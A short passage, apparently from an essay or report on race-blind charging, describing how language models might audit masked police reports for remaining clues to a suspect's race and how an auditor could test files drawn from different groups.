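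Masked police reports can have the same problem, as the pilot of race-blind charging showed. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) describes a way to use language models to look for remaining clues to a suspect's race. A model may lack an experienced prosecutor's local knowledge, but it may detect patterns that a person would miss.

An auditor could use this method to screen real files before adding new cues and then check whether the results differ between files that originally came from different groups. The files will still lack evidence the system never collected, so the auditor would have to obtain it separately to include it in the experiment.
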